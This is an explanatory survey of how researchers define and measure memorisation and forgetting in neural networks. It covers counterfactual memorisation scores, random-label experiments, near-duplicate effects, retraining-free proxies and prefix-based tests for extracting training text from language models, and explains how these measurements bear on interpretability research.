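# Measuring memorisation and forgetting in neural networks, and using the measurements in interpretability research

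## What the two words mean and what a measurement must settle

Memorisation means, loosely, that a neural network has stored something specific to a training example rather than a pattern that the example shares with others. Forgetting means that a network has lost something it had stored. Privacy researchers study both because a language model can reveal personal details from its training text. Interpretability researchers, who study how the inside of a network produces its behaviour, want to know where a network stores memorised data and whether they can remove it. All of this work starts with a measurement, but researchers have defined each word as several precise quantities, and two of these can lead to opposite conclusions about the same network.

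### Training, probability and output

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. An image classifier, for example, takes in a picture and returns a label such as "cat". Training adjusts the parameters in many small steps to bring down the loss, a number that is high when the network's outputs on the training examples are wrong. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK* (the letters stand for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of survey), write training as a search for the parameters $\theta^*$ with the smallest total loss:

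$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a training input, $y_i$ its correct label, $f_\theta(x_i)$ the network's output and $L$ the loss on that one example. But developers want a network that does well on inputs that played no part in training. This is called generalisation, and they estimate it on a separate test set. An epoch is one full pass through the training data. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved during training, and researchers can use a series of checkpoints to see when a network learned something or lost it.

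A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that actually follow gives the model's probability for the whole sequence. The usual loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, so a low loss on a text means that the model assigned high probabilities to its tokens on average.

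Producing text takes one more step, decoding, which turns the probabilities into tokens. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time. Sampling draws each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 at each position in a 32-token passage. Greedy decoding then reproduces the whole passage. Sampling reproduces it with probability $0.9^{32}$, or about 3.4%, so a researcher who draws ten samples from the same model will probably miss it.

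It therefore helps to distinguish a model from its outputs. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) describes memorisation as a property of the model, which assigns unusually high probability to particular training sequences, and treats outputs as a way of observing that property. *SoK* (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey on large language models, adds that tests on outputs underestimate what the parameters store, since someone may later find a better way to extract it.

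Another way to look for traces of an example is membership inference, which means guessing whether the example was in the training data. The simplest method guesses that it was if the model's loss on it falls below a fixed threshold. But *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) explains that some examples have a low loss whether or not the model trained on them, and others keep a high loss even after training. Better methods therefore set a separate threshold for each example, typically by comparing models trained with and without it. A successful guess shows that the model holds some trace of the example, but not what the trace is.

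### Rote recall and lost knowledge

People usually call something memorised when it was learned by rote rather than understood. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a thought experiment. A German speaker and an English speaker both learn the same German paragraph by heart and can recite it without a mistake. Intuitively, the English speaker relied more on memorisation, because they had to store a string of letters. The German speaker knows the grammar and vocabulary, and could have guessed many of the next words before reading the paragraph.

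So a perfect recitation does not by itself measure memorisation in this sense. Ghosh and colleagues also point out that many language models can count from 1 to 1000, and could do so without having trained on that exact string. We need to measure the part of the recitation that general knowledge does not account for. This is fairly easy to judge in people, because we know who speaks German. For a model, we have to estimate how well it would have predicted the paragraph had it never seen it. Much of the disagreement between measures comes from making this estimate differently or skipping it.

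There is also no sharp line between memorising and generalising. Hartmann and colleagues describe memorisation roughly as learning with little generalisation, and put tasks on a scale: repeating a fact from the training data needs no generalisation, imitating an author's style needs some, and writing a new story needs a lot. They acknowledge that nobody has drawn a clear boundary. Usynin and colleagues mention k-nearest neighbours, which memorises all its training examples but can still generalise, because it classifies a new input by looking up the most similar ones. In *Memorization in deep learning*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found inconsistent and sometimes contradictory definitions across the field, and many papers that use "memorisation" as a synonym for "learning" or "fitting". For example, they object to a measure called "exact memorisation" that is only the share of next tokens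 a model predicts correctly.

Forgetting also has no unified definition despite decades of study, as Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) observe in *Forgetting is Everywhere*. They take the common core to be the loss of previously acquired knowledge. Some researchers equate forgetting with drift in the parameters and others with falling performance on earlier tasks, but both can mislead. Sanati and colleagues prove that a learner that updates by applying Bayes' rule exactly forgets nothing by their definition, although its parameters change with each observation. A network can also lose knowledge without any immediate drop in performance.

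In one thought experiment by Sanati and colleagues, somebody swaps the output labels of a perfectly trained two-class classifier. The parameters are unchanged, but the answers are now wrong. Sanati and colleagues count this as forgetting because they define forgetting by what the learner predicts. A researcher who asks what the network still stores would say it has forgotten nothing, since undoing the swap restores the correct answers. In another of their thought experiments, a network that recognises handwritten digits gets every "4" in the test set right, then gets some of them wrong after further training. It had not memorised those images, because it never trained on them, but it has lost the ability to recognise some of them.

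That second case is a reason to be careful with Wei and colleagues' statement that forgetting is the opposite of memorisation. The statement is nearly true for single training examples. Jagielski and colleagues say that a training procedure has forgotten an example if, some number of steps after it last used the example, a privacy attack such as membership inference succeeds against that example no more often than a set rate. But they also point out that a network can become less accurate on a whole class of inputs while keeping detectable traces of individual examples, and that it can stay accurate without such traces because it generalises.

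### The random-label experiments

The loose sense of memorisation was adequate while researchers assumed that a network which memorised its data would generalise badly. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) made that assumption hard to keep. The researchers replaced every label in standard image collections with a random one, so nothing in the images could help to predict the labels. On CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, a small version of the Inception network still reached 100% accuracy on the training data, but scored 9.78% on test images, which is chance level. With the true labels and the same settings, it also reached 100% in training and scored 85.75% on the test. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images in a thousand classes, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. The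 researchers had not retuned the training settings, and fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones.

A random label has no pattern behind it, so a network that gets it right on a training image must have stored something about that image. The experiment shows that these networks have the capacity to memorise entire data sets. It doesn't show whether they do so when the labels are real, because training accuracy is 100% either way. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes the remaining puzzle of why such networks generalise well even though the class of functions they can fit is not simple.

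Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, replied that networks do not simply memorise real data. They trained a network for one epoch a hundred times, each time from a new random start. With real images, the network consistently got many examples right and others wrong, as one would expect if simple patterns covered only some of the examples. With images of pure noise, the differences in how often it got each example right looked like chance. In another test, they randomised only some of the labels. Accuracy on held-out real data peaked before the network had fitted the randomly labelled examples, which suggests that it learned the shared patterns first and memorised the exceptions later.

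Arpit and colleagues acknowledged that they had no formal definition of memorisation. As a stand-in, they used whatever networks do when they train on noise. This works for comparing whole training runs, but it cannot show which photographs in an ordinary data set a network has memorised. Training on noise also involves more than memorising. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that networks trained this way pick up properties of the images themselves, and that starting from one can help later training on new images. The other candidate was the generalisation gap, the difference between loss on test data and loss on training data. Usynin and colleagues reject it because an average over the whole data set cannot identify a single memorised example. Researchers therefore needed definitions that apply to one example at a time.

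### Five choices behind every measure

A definition of memorisation or forgetting has to specify the unit, the baseline, the score, the cutoff, and whether the result describes one trained model or the training procedure.

The unit is whatever the network is supposed to have stored or lost. For a classifier it is usually the label of one example, and for a language model an exact sequence of tokens. Hartmann and colleagues argue for a wider range that includes facts, algorithms, writing styles and properties of the training data as a whole. A model that cannot repeat a sentence word for word may still answer a question about the fact in it, and a test for verbatim text will miss that stored fact. In work on forgetting, the unit ranges from a single example to a whole task.

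A measurement of memorisation can describe either one trained model or the procedure that produced it. Two training runs on the same data, from different random starting points, end in different parameters. A researcher who prompts one released model and checks its output for a page of a novel learns about that model, but the output does not establish that the next training run would store the page as well. To learn about the training procedure, a researcher can train many networks with and without the page and average the results, though the average does not establish that a particular model contains it.

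Memorisation and forgetting have to be measured against a baseline level of performance, and the choice of baseline can reverse a result. Ghosh and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters, on strings from an artificial language, and tracked three strings that occurred at different frequencies. Under a fixed loss threshold, the most frequent string counted as memorised first, at epoch 6, and the other two followed at epochs 10 and 12. When they instead compared each string's loss with that of a model trained without the string, the rarest string came first and the most frequent last. This order was the same whether they used the other model's loss at the same epoch or the lowest loss it reached. A frequent string shares more of its grammar with the rest of the data, so a model can predict much of it without having seen it.

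The natural baseline for forgetting is the network's own earlier performance. But new training can also improve performance on old tasks. As Sanati and colleagues note, measures of this kind seldom separate the gains from the losses, so the two can cancel out and leave no visible change.

The score is the quantity being compared: loss, accuracy, an exact match of the output, or the success rate of an attack. Some scores lose more information than others. If a two-class classifier's confidence in the right answer falls from 99% to 51%, its loss rises sharply but its accuracy does not change.

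A cutoff, one of the five choices, turns the score into a yes or a no, and labels from a strict cutoff can be hard to reproduce. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a family of language models with public training data and checkpoints. They used a common rule that counts a sequence as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, greedily produces the next 32 without an error. They could not confirm the label for around 10–20% of the sequences they drew from an existing list of memorised ones. Only a small fraction of tokens differed, and they suspect the cause was small numerical differences in hardware and code. They did not think this harmed their analysis, but they doubt that such a strict rule makes a robust definition.

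### Why interpretability depends on the sorting

An interpretability study of memorisation typically sorts examples into memorised and not memorised, then looks for differences between the two groups inside the network. If the sorting is wrong, the explanation will be wrong too, and later steps may not reveal the error. A researcher who puts number sequences in the memorised group may find the network's mechanism for counting and report it as a memory store. If the memorised examples occur hundreds of times in the training data and the others occur once, the difference between the groups may only reflect repetition.

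Eichin and colleagues guarded against both errors. They removed sequences with repeating parts and code samples, which often contained boilerplate. They also made separate memorised and control groups for sequences that occur up to five times in the training data and for sequences that occur more often. Each group had 32 sequences, so an error rate of 10–20% in the labels would affect three to six of them.

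Matching on frequency does not control for predictability, and one of their own results suggests that this is a real problem. The loss on the rare memorised sequences separated from the loss on the control groups after about 1,000 training steps, less than 1% of the run. If a sequence occurs at most five times in the whole run and its occurrences are spread evenly, the chance that it has appeared by then is no more than about 5%. Storage can therefore hardly explain the early gap for most of these sequences. More likely, the text was easier to predict from the start, or the model had seen near-copies that the count of exact duplicates missed. In either case, an internal difference between the groups at that stage may have little to do with memorising those particular sequences, and the 32-token rule cannot determine whether it does.

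Random labels avoid this difficulty, because a network can give the correct answer on a randomly labelled training image only by having stored it. We can therefore be almost certain which examples were memorised. Usynin and colleagues note that researchers commonly use random labels to study whether memorisation is located in particular parts of a network. However, the examples are artificial, and Arpit and colleagues had already found that networks learn noise differently from real data.

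## Comparing models trained with and without an example

When training labels are random, researchers can be nearly certain what a network memorised, but they mostly want to study real examples with correct labels. A network may label a training photograph of a bee correctly because it learned what bees look like from other photographs, or because it stored something about this particular one. To find out, researchers can train a new network without the photograph and check whether it also labels the photograph correctly.

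### Label memorisation

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, made this comparison into a definition. Take a training algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ and a data set $S$ in which example $i$ has input $x_i$ and label $y_i$. The memorisation of that label is

$$\mathrm{mem}(i)=P\big(h_{\text{with}}(x_i)=y_i\big)-P\big(h_{\text{without}}(x_i)=y_i\big)$$

where $h_{\text{with}}$ is a network that $\mathcal{A}$ produces from all of $S$, and $h_{\text{without}}$ is one that it produces from $S$ with example $i$ taken out. The definition uses probabilities because two training runs on the same data can end in networks that disagree about the bee.

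Suppose a researcher trains 100 networks on the full data set, and 90 label the bee correctly. She then trains 100 networks without the photograph, and 30 label it correctly. The score is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.6. The 30% is the baseline, the accuracy networks reach on this photograph by learning from other examples. If 85 of the networks trained without the photograph had been right, the score would have been only 0.05. With 100 networks in each group, the score of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.055, so the true value could plausibly lie between 0.49 and 0.71.

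A low score can also mean that the networks never learned the example. If 10 of 100 networks trained with the photograph get it right, and 5 of 100 trained without it do, the score is again 0.05. It is therefore worth reporting both accuracies along with the difference.

Feldman suggests counting a label as memorised when its score exceeds a fixed value such as 0.5. He also notes that the average score over a data set equals the generalisation gap in expectation. If training accuracy is 20 points higher than test accuracy, the average score should be about 0.2.

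### Counterfactual memorisation of text

A document in a language model's training data has no label to get right or wrong. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, therefore replaced the probability of a correct label with a general performance measure $M$:

$$\mathrm{mem}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{S\subset D,\,x\in S}[M(\mathcal{A}(S),x)]-\mathbb{E}_{S\subset D,\,x\notin S}[M(\mathcal{A}(S),x)]$$

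Here $D$ is the whole training collection, $S$ is a random subset of it, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over subsets and training runs. They call this counterfactual memorisation. For $M$ they used per-token accuracy, which is how often the model's most probable next token is correct when it is given the true text up to that point. Because the model is given the correct text even after a mistake, a high score does not mean it would produce the document unaided. Other researchers use the loss for $M$, which puts the scores on a different scale.

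### Estimating every score from one set of models

Removing examples one at a time is far too expensive. For a data set of 50,000 examples, it would take millions of training runs to get every score to within a standard deviation of 0.1. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found a way to reuse the same networks for every example:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, each with 70% of the examples.
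2. Train one network on each subset.
3. For a given example, separate the networks that had it in their subset from those that did not.
4. Work out the share of correct answers in each group and subtract.

Only the last two steps have to be repeated for each example, and they need no training. Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the training images, so about 1,400 were trained on any given image and 600 were not. They chose 70% as a compromise, since larger subsets are closer to the full data set but leave fewer networks trained without a given example. With 2,000 networks, their error bound is about 0.05 for every example. They also trained 4,000 networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images in 100 classes.

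However, this estimates a slightly different quantity from Feldman's original score: the average effect of adding an example to a random 70% of the data. The networks are also somewhat weaker, with 72.3% test accuracy on CIFAR-100 against about 76% for a network trained on everything. The subset size also matters when an example has a close copy. The copy is missing from a 70% subset about 30% of the time, which makes the example's score higher than it would be if the copy were always there. Scores from different subset sizes are therefore not directly comparable.

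About 32% of ImageNet examples had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. When Feldman and Zhang removed all of these and trained again, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6 points. The memorised examples therefore contributed more to test accuracy than average, although many had no obvious use. On inspection, the high-scoring examples were a mixture of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled images.

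Zhang and colleagues applied the same method to text. They trained 400 models for each of three collections, each model on a random 25% of about two million documents. The models had around 112 million parameters. To check whether 400 was enough, they compared the rankings from separate groups of models. Agreement was already levelling off near its maximum with 96 models per group.

The highest-scoring text was mostly unusual, such as passages in capital letters, tables and pages in several languages. News reports of specific events had intermediate to high scores. Articles that a website had generated from a template, changing only the company name and the prices, scored around 0.04. Some of the hardest documents also scored low, because even the models trained on them had not learned them.

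These models trained for 60 epochs, although they began to overfit after about five. Zhang and colleagues found that memorisation kept growing with the number of epochs, so a model of this kind would probably memorise less in a single epoch than they measured.

### Why accurate learning might require memorisation

Feldman introduced his definition to explain why networks that fit mislabelled and bizarre training examples still do well on new data. He starts from the observation that many data sets have a long tail, in which rare kinds of example together make up a large share of the total. Photographs of birds, for instance, can be grouped by their combination of species, angle and lighting, and most of these groups are small. He calls each group a subpopulation.

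In a training set of $n$ examples, some subpopulations will appear exactly once. Suppose the network can't predict the label of that single example from the rest of the data. If the subpopulation makes up about $1/n$ of the data distribution, memorising the label should improve test accuracy, because similar examples will appear in the test set. If the subpopulation is far rarer, memorising the label will barely help. The network can't distinguish these cases from one example, so to memorise all the useful labels it must also memorise the ones that barely help.

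Feldman turns this into a lower bound on a learner's expected error:

$$\mathrm{err}\;\geq\;\mathrm{opt}+\tau_1\cdot\mathbb{E}[\text{number of single examples it gets wrong}]$$

Here $\mathrm{opt}$ is the lowest error any learner could reach, and

$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

where $\alpha$ is the frequency of a subpopulation. In words, $\tau_1$ is the frequency we should expect a subpopulation to have, given that it appeared once in $n$ draws. This is also the share of future data that the learner risks getting wrong by not fitting that one example.

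He works through a case with 50,000 subpopulations and $n = 50{,}000$ training examples, where frequencies follow Zipf's law (the $k$-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to $1/k$). About 17% of the training examples are the only one from their subpopulation, and each of these that the learner fails to fit adds at least about $0.47/n$ to its error. A learner that fits none of them, and guesses among ten classes instead, therefore has an error about 7 percentage points above the lowest possible, which is about 15%.

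The argument depends on several assumptions. Enough subpopulations must have a frequency near $1/n$, since otherwise $\tau_1$ is negligible. The label must be hard to predict from the other examples. A network that has already learned about birds elsewhere might not need to memorise the label of a rare one. When some labels are wrong, the observed label must still be the most likely one, and failing to fit it adds less error when it is only slightly more likely than the alternatives. Finally, getting one member of a subpopulation right must help with the others. Feldman shows that this holds for some linear classifiers, and argues that it is likely for deep networks because they behave in similar ways.

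Feldman and Zhang had to test the theory indirectly, because the subpopulations depend on how the network represents the data and need not match any human category. The theory predicts that many memorised training examples each help with one or two particular test examples. They measured this with the same networks, by comparing accuracy on a test image between networks trained with a given training image and networks trained without it.

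On ImageNet they found 1,641 pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a test image by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs included 1,462 test images, 1,298 of which were each paired with only one training image. On CIFAR-100, removing the training images in such pairs lowered test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Nearly all of that loss came from the 888 test images in those pairs.

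This is good evidence that memorised examples can help, though part of the benefit comes from flaws in the benchmarks. When the effect on a test image exceeded 40 points, the training and test images were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. More than 80% of the effects were smaller, and most of those pairs were similar images from different sources. The theory concerns labels and near-optimal accuracy, so it doesn't show that a language model has to store passages word for word, or that a network could not learn reasonably well while memorising less.

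### Near-duplicates can hide a memorised text

If a training collection contains ten copies of a press release, removing one barely affects the model, because it can still learn the text from the other nine. The press release's counterfactual score will be near zero even if the model can recite it. Zhang and colleagues designed the score this way to filter out common text and find rare information. Among the roughly 38,000 documents in their news collection with at least one near-duplicate, the correlation between the number of near-duplicates and the score was −0.39.

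This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what a model can reproduce. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured how large it can be in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*. They fine-tuned 1,000 copies of GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, each on a random half of a set of question-and-answer records. The set contained 1,000 unique records and 100 others that each came in five versions: the original, and four copies with one token of the answer replaced at random. They used the loss as the performance measure. They then gave each model the questions and compared its answers with the correct ones using BLEU, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1.

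| | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Average counterfactual score (difference in loss) | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| Average BLEU between the model's answer and the true answer | 0.070 | 0.363 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

The records with near-duplicates had counterfactual scores about a third as high as those of the other records, yet the models reproduced them far more closely. Ranking the records by this score would have put the ones most at risk of extraction near the bottom.

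The last row of the table gives a way to notice the error. Meeus and colleagues measured how much every record affected the loss on every other record. A unique record affected its own loss about nine times as much as any other record did, while a record with near-duplicates affected its own loss only slightly more than its copies did. The same check worked on CIFAR-10 images, where nobody had planted any copies. Among images with an above-median score, the one with the lowest ratio had a score of 0.6680, and a near-duplicate in the training set affected it by 0.6681.

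The obvious remedy is to leave out the whole group of near-duplicates. The score then measures what the model learned from all versions of the text, but the researcher has to decide how similar two texts must be to count as near-duplicates.

### Scores depend on the other data and on the training procedure

Removing quite different examples can also change an example's score. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) showed this with membership inference in *The Privacy Onion Effect*. Like the counterfactual score, their attack compares networks trained with and without the example, but they measured the attacker's success rather than the difference in accuracy.

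Researchers trained 200,000 small networks on CIFAR-10 and tested an attack for identifying which images were in the training data. They then removed the 5,000 images that were easiest to identify and trained again. The attack was set to wrongly flag one in 10,000 images that were not in the training data. Before the removal, it identified 1.5% of all the training images, but only 0.1% of the 45,000 that were kept. After retraining, it identified 0.6% of those 45,000, so removing the most vulnerable images had made some of the others vulnerable.

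Carlini and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations for the increase in vulnerability. The scores contained very little noise, since two separate sets of 100,000 networks agreed on 4,974 of the 5,000 most vulnerable images. The smaller data set was not the cause, because removing 5,000 random images had almost no effect. Freed capacity to memorise other images did not explain the increase either, because adding 5,000 unrelated images with random labels did not reverse it. The effect was local. For ten of the images that became more vulnerable, removing just 25 well-chosen neighbours produced more than half of the change.

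A memorisation score is specific to the data set used to compute it. If a researcher cleans the data afterwards, for example by removing outliers or duplicates, she needs to compute the scores again.

Scores also depend on the network. Feldman and Zhang compared four image architectures on CIFAR-100 and found that they memorised similar sets of examples, with larger differences between architectures that differed more in accuracy. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) found that memorisation was stronger and lasted longer in the larger language models of the Pythia family, and that it also depended on the learning rate and the order of the data. Feldman and Zhang published their scores, but these may not apply to a much larger or more accurate network.

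Another limitation, which matters most for interpretability, is that the score is an average over many training runs, while an interpretability researcher usually studies one network. In the bee example, she might pick one of the ten networks that get the photograph wrong despite having trained on it. Even if she picks one of the 90 that get it right, about 30 of those would probably have been right anyway, assuming that seeing the photograph never does harm, and she can't identify them from the score. The problem mostly disappears for scores close to 1, because nearly every network then gets the example right only if it trained on it. Choosing such examples is safer than setting a cutoff at 0.3 or 0.5, although it leaves a smaller and less typical set to study.

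Training just one more network without the photograph would not settle the matter either. Zhang and colleagues note that the randomness in a single training run usually obscures the effect of one example.

### Estimating memorisation without retraining

Nobody can train hundreds of copies of a large language model to study its memory, so researchers have looked for substitutes.

Lesci and colleagues use the checkpoints of a single training run and borrow a method from economics called difference-in-differences. Models of this kind see each batch of text once, at a known step. Let $\bar{Y}_c(g)$ be the average log-probability that the checkpoint at step $c$ gives to the batch used at step $g$, and $\bar{Y}_c(\infty)$ the same average for held-out text. The estimate is

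$$\hat{\tau}_{g,c}=\big(\bar{Y}_c(g)-\bar{Y}_{g-1}(g)\big)-\big(\bar{Y}_c(\infty)-\bar{Y}_{g-1}(\infty)\big)$$

Suppose the average for a batch rises from −300 just before the model trains on it to −270 at a later checkpoint. Over the same period, the average for held-out text rises from −305 to −285. The batch improved by 30 and the held-out text by 20, so we attribute the remaining 10 to training on the batch.

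This estimate describes the actual model and requires no new training. Lesci and colleagues prove that it is correct on average under two assumptions. The first is that, if the model had not trained on the batch, its performance on the batch would have improved by as much as its performance on the held-out text. The second is that training on the batch has no effect before it happens. The batch and the held-out text need not be equally easy. The proof does not show how closely the estimate agrees with results from retrained models, but the first assumption can be partly checked. It is doubtful if average performance on the batch and on the held-out text already drifts apart before the model reaches the batch.

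The main drawback is that the result is an average over a batch, so one heavily memorised document among many ordinary ones would barely change it. The method is useful for studying when a model memorises and how long the effect lasts, but it cannot identify which individual documents the model memorised.

Influence functions do give a number for each example. They estimate what retraining would do from the final network alone. Since memorisation is the influence of an example on itself, researchers also call it self-influence, and the estimate is

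$$\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

where $\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$ describes how the loss on example $z$ changes with each parameter, and $H$ describes how the training loss curves around the final parameters $\hat\theta$. The formula rests on mathematical conditions that deep networks do not meet. Usynin and colleagues report that several studies found a poor correlation with the results of actually leaving examples out, and that it seems to get worse as networks become larger and deeper. They recommend retraining wherever it is affordable.

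As a different shortcut, Feldman and Zhang trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept every layer except the last, and trained only a new last layer on each subset. This was 720 times faster, but it found only 38 examples with a score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 for full retraining. The layers they kept had already learned from every example, so no example was fully left out of any network's training. They concluded that most of the memorisation happens before the last layer.

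Tracking how hard an example is to learn can also help us measure memorisation. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe a running tally of whether a network classifies the example correctly during a single training run. The tally had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the consistency score, which requires retraining and measures the accuracy of networks that did not train on the example. This correlation is high, but the consistency score is only one of the two accuracies compared in the memorisation score. Feldman and Zhang note that memorisation is typically one minus the consistency score, because networks fit nearly all their training data. The tally is therefore likely to mislead us about examples that a network never fits.

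Another candidate is the curvature of the loss around an example. If a network has stored an isolated image, its loss may be low at exactly that image and rise steeply when the pixels change slightly. Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, define the input curvature of an example $x$ as

$$\mathrm{Curv}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\mathcal{A}(S)}\big[\lVert\nabla_x^2\,\ell(\phi,x)\rVert_F^2\big]$$

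which adds up the squares of all the second derivatives of the loss $\ell$ with respect to the input and averages over trained parameters $\phi$. (Curvature with respect to the network's weights is a different quantity.) In classifiers, earlier work had proved an upper limit on Feldman's score that depends on input curvature. An upper limit only works in one direction, because an example with high curvature can still have a low score.

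Sule and colleagues studied diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. They trained models on 128 to 4,096 ImageNet images, and on 128 or 10,240 photographs of faces. They generated 10,000 images from each model and counted an image as memorised if it was much closer to its nearest training image than to its second nearest. Average curvature on the training images began to rise while the share of memorised images was still flat, and then the two rose together. In the experiments on faces, the onset of memorisation was clearer in the gap between curvature on training images and curvature on held-out images.

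The method failed for individual images, because once a model was memorising heavily, an image's curvature did not predict how often the model copied it. So the researchers turned to a counterfactual score for diffusion models, the difference in the log-probability of generating an image with and without that image in the training data. They proved bounds on this score that depend on the curvature of a model trained *without* the image. Computing that curvature for every image requires the retraining that a proxy is meant to avoid. The bounds also contain a term that may grow with the size of the data set, and the researchers call the result a plausibility argument.

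In a small comparison with retraining, they removed the ten most memorised images together from training sets of 128 and 1,024 images, then trained again. The curvature at the removed images roughly followed the difference in loss between the two models during training. But late in training, when both models had badly overfitted, the curvature rose while the difference in loss continued to indicate increasing memorisation. Because all ten images were heavily memorised, the test could not show whether curvature separates memorised images from others.

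## Prompting a trained model to reproduce its training data

A researcher can test a language model for memorised text by giving it the beginning of a training passage and checking whether it produces the rest. Most published measurements of memorisation in language models use this method. It doesn't require training a second model, and the result describes the specific model under study, whereas a counterfactual score averages over many training runs.

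### The basic test

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, describe the version that many later studies follow:

1. Choose a sequence from the training data, for example 100 tokens long.
2. Split it into a prefix and a suffix, often of 50 tokens each.
3. Give the model the prefix and let it generate as many tokens as the suffix has, using greedy decoding.
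4. Count the sequence as extracted if the output matches the suffix exactly.

Suppose the training data contain the line "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model is given "My phone number is" and continues with "555-6789", the number counts as extracted. Researchers call this test discoverable extraction. Carlini and colleagues tested for continuations of 50 tokens, which averaged 127 characters in their data, longer than a typical English sentence.

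The test takes much less computation than retraining, but still a substantial amount. The largest model that Carlini and colleagues studied in detail had six billion parameters and produced about one 100-token output per second, so checking all 800 gigabytes of its training data would have taken one graphics processor more than 30 years. They instead checked samples of about 50,000 sequences, which took a few hours. Developers now routinely publish extraction rates in the technical reports for new models, as Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) note in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*.

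The researcher needs a text that was in the training data, or that she has good reason to think was in it. The test works best on models that only continue a prompt. A chatbot may reply to the prefix instead, so Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) left chatbots out of their experiments in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*.

### Choosing the prompt with or without the training data

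*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) gave an earlier definition that allows any prompt. It defines a string as extractable if the string is the model's most probable continuation of some prefix. The string is $k$-eidetic memorised ("eidetic" means photographic) if it is extractable and appears in at most $k$ training documents. A low $k$ matters for privacy because it separates one person's phone number from, say, the spelling of a common word. The definition counts documents rather than occurrences, so a phone number that appears five times on one web page and nowhere else still has $k = 1$.

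If any prefix were allowed, every string would be extractable, because many models will repeat whatever sentence a prompt tells them to repeat. The researchers avoided this by using only short prefixes, though they acknowledged that no simple change to the definition would solve the problem. The value of $k$ describes how rare the text is, not how readily the model produces it. More recent work often combines $k$ with the prefix test. For example, *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) used 50-token prefixes and suffixes from sequences that occur only once in the training data.

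Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, distinguished two kinds of memorisation that earlier definitions had mixed. A sequence is discoverably memorised if the model completes it from its true prefix, which an auditor with the training data can test. It is extractably memorised if somebody without access to that data can find a prompt that makes the model produce it, so this definition is closer to describing what an attacker can get.

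To measure the second, they prompted open models with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia and searched the training data for every 50-token string in the output. They chose 50 tokens after comparing news articles written later than the largest training sets. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe. For GPT-Neo 6B, a model with six billion parameters, they then compared the results with a list of sequences that Carlini and colleagues had tested in 2022 using the true prefixes:

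| | Completed from the true prefix | Not completed from the true prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Produced from random prompts | 1,799 | 618 |
| Not produced from random prompts | 3,211 | 11,019 |

Random prompting found about 36% of the sequences that the true prefixes had revealed, even after the model had generated several hundred billion tokens, so an attacker without the training data misses many of them. But the attack also found 618 sequences that the true prefixes had missed (top right cell), about a quarter of all those it found. This is a problem for the auditor because researchers often treat discoverable memorisation as an upper limit on what an attacker could extract. Nasr and colleagues suspect that the true prefixes missed these sequences because of greedy decoding.

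### Counting attempts

Greedy decoding can fail to reproduce a sequence that the model is quite likely to produce with random sampling. Hayes and colleagues give an example from Pythia 12B. The model's most probable token was correct for the first 36 tokens of a 50-token suffix. At the 37th, the correct token was only the second most probable, so greedy decoding chose the wrong one and its output did not return to the suffix. Given the correct 37th token, the model's most probable token would have been correct at every remaining position. With random sampling, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the entire suffix.

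Their remedy, probabilistic extraction, replaces the yes or no of the greedy test with the probability of the suffix:

$$p=\prod_{t=1}^{m}P(s_t\mid \text{prefix},s_1,\dots,s_{t-1})$$

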